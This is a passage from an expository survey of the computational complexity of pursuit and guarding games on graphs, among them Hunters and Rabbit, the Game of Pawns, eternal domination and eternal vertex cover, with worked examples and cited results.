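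A traveller who cannot see all the deletions has to keep track of which sets of deletions are still possible. In the same example, there are $2^{166{,}751}$ collections of such sets, so limited sight can make the game exponentially larger even when the budget is tiny. It probably matters whether the traveller sees no deletions or only adjacent ones, because a traveller who learns nothing along the way can plan the whole route in advance, while one who sees adjacent deletions can react to them, which gives both players real choices.

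### Hunting an invisible rabbit

In Hunters and Rabbit, the rabbit has to survive forever, and the hunters cannot see it. In each round, $k$ hunters shoot at up to $k$ vertices anywhere in the graph. If they miss, the rabbit has to move to a neighbouring vertex. Ben-Ameur and Maddaloni (2026) proved in *PSPACE-completeness of the Hunters and Rabbit game* that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether $k$ hunters can be certain of hitting the rabbit.

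The hunters learn nothing until they hit the rabbit, so their strategy is a fixed list of shots. To check it, we only need to track the set of vertices where the rabbit might be. One hunter can catch a rabbit on the path $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$ in four rounds:

| Round | Possible places before the shot | Shot | Possible places after the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ | $b$ | $a$, $c$, $d$ |
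| 2 | $b$, $c$, $d$ | $c$ | $b$, $d$ |
| 3 | $a$, $c$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| 4 | $b$ | $b$ | None |

The set of vertices where the rabbit could be accounts for all of its choices, so only the hunters have decisions to make. A graph with $n$ vertices has $2^n$ such sets, and a shortest winning list of shots never repeats a set. A nondeterministic machine can therefore guess the shots one round at a time while storing only the current set and a counter. By Savitch's theorem, the problem is in PSPACE. Cops and Robbers is harder, unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, because the cops can see the robber and have to react to his moves.

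The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a single word takes all $m$ given finite automata to accepting states. A finite automaton is a simple machine that changes state as it reads a word letter by letter. In these automata, each letter has an inverse that undoes it, which the reduction requires because the rabbit can walk along an edge in either direction.

The reduction uses $9m$ hunters and a refuge of $9m+2$ vertices, all adjacent to one another. If the rabbit gets into the refuge, it always has more vertices to move to than the hunters can shoot at. Many other vertices lead directly to the refuge, so the hunters have to shoot at each one as soon as the rabbit might be on it. Ben-Ameur and Maddaloni call these vertices guards.

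With two automata, there are 18 hunters. Suppose the rabbit might be at either of two vertices, which represent the current states of the automata. The simulation of a letter takes two rounds:

1. The rabbit can move to ten guards or to ten other vertices, two for each of the four letters and two for a final test. The hunters have to shoot at all the guards, which leaves eight shots for the other ten vertices. They spare the two that belong to the letter they want.
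2. The rabbit can now move to 16 guards, back to the two old states or on to the two new ones. The hunters shoot at the guards and the old states, so only the new states remain.

If the hunters choose the test instead of a letter, the rabbit can next move only to 16 guards and the two current states, so the hunters can shoot at all 18 and win. But a test vertex also leads to the refuge if its automaton isn't in an accepting state, so the test works only when both automata accept.

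When hunters shoot at an invisible rabbit on a graph, the problem is NP-complete if the input sets a polynomial limit on the number of rounds. It is in NP because a nondeterministic machine can guess the whole list of shots. With only one hunter, the game can be solved in polynomial time on undirected graphs but remains PSPACE-complete on directed graphs. Cops and Robbers with a fixed number of cops has only polynomially many positions, whereas with an invisible rabbit there can be exponentially many sets of possible places even for one hunter.

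The game is also PSPACE-complete if the rabbit may stay where it is. This version is equivalent to fighting a fire that starts at every vertex. In each round, the firefighters put out the fire at up to $k$ vertices, and it then spreads from the vertices still burning to their neighbours. The burning vertices correspond to the vertices where the rabbit could be.

### When control of the vertices changes hands

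In the games so far, each player always controls the same pieces. Avni, Ghorpade and Guha (2023), in *A Game of Pawns*, study games in which control changes during play. The players move a token around a graph. Each vertex belongs to a pawn, and whoever controls that pawn moves the token from there. The attacker tries to bring the token to a target, and the defender has to keep it away forever. After a player moves the token, the opponent may be able to take one of that player's pawns.

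The complexity depends on the rule for taking pawns and on how many vertices each pawn owns. A dash marks a combination for which Avni and colleagues list no result.

| Rule for taking pawns | One vertex per pawn | Several vertices per pawn | Pawns may share vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker takes pawns, at most $k$ in total | Polynomial time | NP-hard | PSPACE-complete |
| The opponent may take one after each move | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
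| The opponent must take one after each move | – | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| The opponent must take or give one after each move | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | – |

All these games are in EXPTIME, because $d$ pawns give $2^d$ ways to divide control. The polynomial-time results use modified attractor algorithms that avoid listing all these divisions.

Suppose each pawn owns one vertex and taking pawns is optional. The ordinary rule for attacker vertices then fails, because when the attacker moves the token to a vertex next to the target, the defender can take that vertex's pawn and move the token elsewhere. The modified algorithm adds a vertex next to the winning set only if all its edges lead to the set or to other vertices next to the set. If the attacker controls the vertex, he moves into the set. If the defender controls it, she can at best move to another vertex next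 to the set, and the attacker then takes that vertex's pawn and moves into the set. The algorithm also needs a separate rule for vertices the defender controls at the start.

Under this rule, having more pawns can hurt a player. Suppose the only edge from $v_0$ leads to $v_1$, and from there the token can move to the target or to a dead end. If the defender controls both vertices, she has to move the token to $v_1$. The attacker then takes the pawn of $v_1$ and wins by moving the token to the target. If the attacker controls $v_0$ instead, he has to make the move to $v_1$ himself and cannot take a pawn afterwards, so the defender keeps $v_1$ and moves the token to the dead end.

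When a pawn owns several vertices, taking it in one place also changes who moves in other places, and the players can use this to store information. Avni and colleagues first introduce games in which some edges have locks, and crossing certain other edges opens or closes them. The locks can record the tape of an alternating machine with polynomial memory, which makes these games EXPTIME-complete. They then simulate the locks with pawns.

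This doesn't happen if only the attacker can take pawns and his captures are permanent, like deletions in Nemesis. In a winning attack, he never needs more than $|V|$ turns between captures, where $|V|$ is the number of vertices, so the game is short enough for depth-first search.

### Eternal domination

In eternal domination, guards protect the vertices of a graph against an endless series of attacks. On each turn, the attacker chooses a vertex without a guard, and a guard must move there from a neighbouring vertex. In the basic version, the other guards stay where they are.

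The defence needs at least as many guards as there are vertices in the largest set with no two adjacent. The attacker can attack these vertices one after another, and no guard can answer two of the attacks. If we divide the graph into groups in which all the vertices are adjacent to one another, one guard per group is enough.

On a cycle of five vertices, these bounds are two and three, and three guards are necessary. Two guards would have to start with one vertex between them. If the attacker chooses that vertex, one guard moves there. The guards are then adjacent, and neither can reach the vertex opposite them. But if all the guards may move after each attack, two are enough, because the second guard can step away from the first.

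Bagan, Bousquet and colleagues (2024), in *Fast winning strategies for the attacker in eternal domination*, separate three problems for the version in which one guard moves:

- Finding the smallest number of guards that can hold out forever is coNP-hard, which means at least as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. It is also in EXPTIME, but its exact complexity is open.
- Deciding whether guards at given vertices can hold out forever is EXPTIME-complete. Virgile (2024), in *Mobile Guards’ Strategies for Graph Surveillance and Protection*, proved this.
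- Deciding whether the attacker can win within $t$ turns is PSPACE-hard.

The last problem is PSPACE-hard even on perfect graphs, where the two simple bounds always agree. An algorithm can find the smallest number of guards for these graphs in polynomial time, even though finding the length of the attack is hard.

Bagan and colleagues show that if the guards' vertices are given and the graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices fall into two groups with edges only between them, one can decide in polynomial time whether the guards hold out. The guards hold out exactly when each unguarded vertex can be assigned a neighbouring guard of its own. Each assigned guard then only has to move back and forth along one edge. Otherwise, some set of unguarded vertices on one side has fewer neighbouring guards than vertices, and the attacker wins by attacking them in turn.

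Virgile's result doesn't settle the problem of finding the smallest number of guards, because guards who choose their starting vertices may avoid the difficult positions that the proof relies on. The same obstacle delayed the hardness proof for Cops and Robbers. Virgile overcomes it for directed graphs, where the problem is EXPTIME-complete even if the guards choose where to start. For undirected graphs, the problem is known only to be coNP-hard and in EXPTIME. Šámal and Valla cite an older paper with a somewhat stronger lower bound, but they note that someone later found an error in its completeness proof.

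If all the guards may move after each attack, eternal domination is a special case of the guarding game. The reduction gives each vertex of the graph a partner outside the guarded region and makes all the partners adjacent to one another. An attack on a vertex then corresponds to the robber moving to its partner and threatening to enter. The problem is therefore in the complexity class E. *m-Eternal Domination and Variants on Some Classes of Finite and Infinite Graphs* (Calamoneri and Corò, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard even on special classes of graphs, but a wide gap remains between NP-hardness and membership in E.

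### Eternal vertex cover

In eternal vertex cover, the attacker chooses an edge instead of a vertex. At least one guard must cross that edge, and every other guard may move to a neighbouring vertex or stay where it is. The guards must therefore always occupy at least one end of every edge.

On a path $a$–$b$–$c$, one guard at $b$ covers both edges but can't defend them forever. If the attacker chooses the edge between $a$ and $b$, the guard moves to $a$, which leaves the edge between $b$ and $c$ without a guard. Two guards, starting at $a$ and $b$, are enough. If the attacker chooses the edge between $b$ and $c$, both guards move one step to the right, and they can later move back the same way. If the attacker chooses the edge between $a$ and $b$, the guards swap places.

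Babu, Prabhakaran and Sharma (2020), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Computing the Eternal Vertex Cover Number*, list several easy cases. A tree needs

$$|V|-\ell+1$$

guards, where $\ell$ is the number of leaves, and a cycle of $n$ vertices needs $n/2$, rounded up. They also give a linear-time algorithm for cactus graphs, in which any two cycles share at most one vertex. *Eternal Vertex Cover on Bipartite and Co-Bipartite Graphs* (2022) adds a polynomial-time algorithm for graphs made of two groups of vertices, each with an edge between every two members. But it also proves the problem NP-hard on bipartite graphs, even if no two vertices are more than six steps apart.

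To prove that a certain number of guards is enough, one can list a family of placements and show that, after any attack, the guards can move from one placement in the family to another. *The Minimum Eternal Vertex Cover Problem on a Subclass of Series-Parallel Graphs* (2025) calls such a family an eternal vertex cover class. The family has only two placements for the path of three vertices, but in general it may have exponentially many, so it doesn't provide the short proof that would put the problem in NP. Babu and colleagues report that it was still unknown in 2020 whether the problem is in NP for bipartite graphs.

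Babu and colleagues credit Fomin and colleagues with showing that the general eternal vertex cover problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. The attractor algorithm gives only an exponential time bound, so membership in PSPACE needs a separate argument, which Babu and colleagues don't repeat. If that argument holds, the problem's exact complexity lies somewhere between NP-complete and PSPACE-complete.
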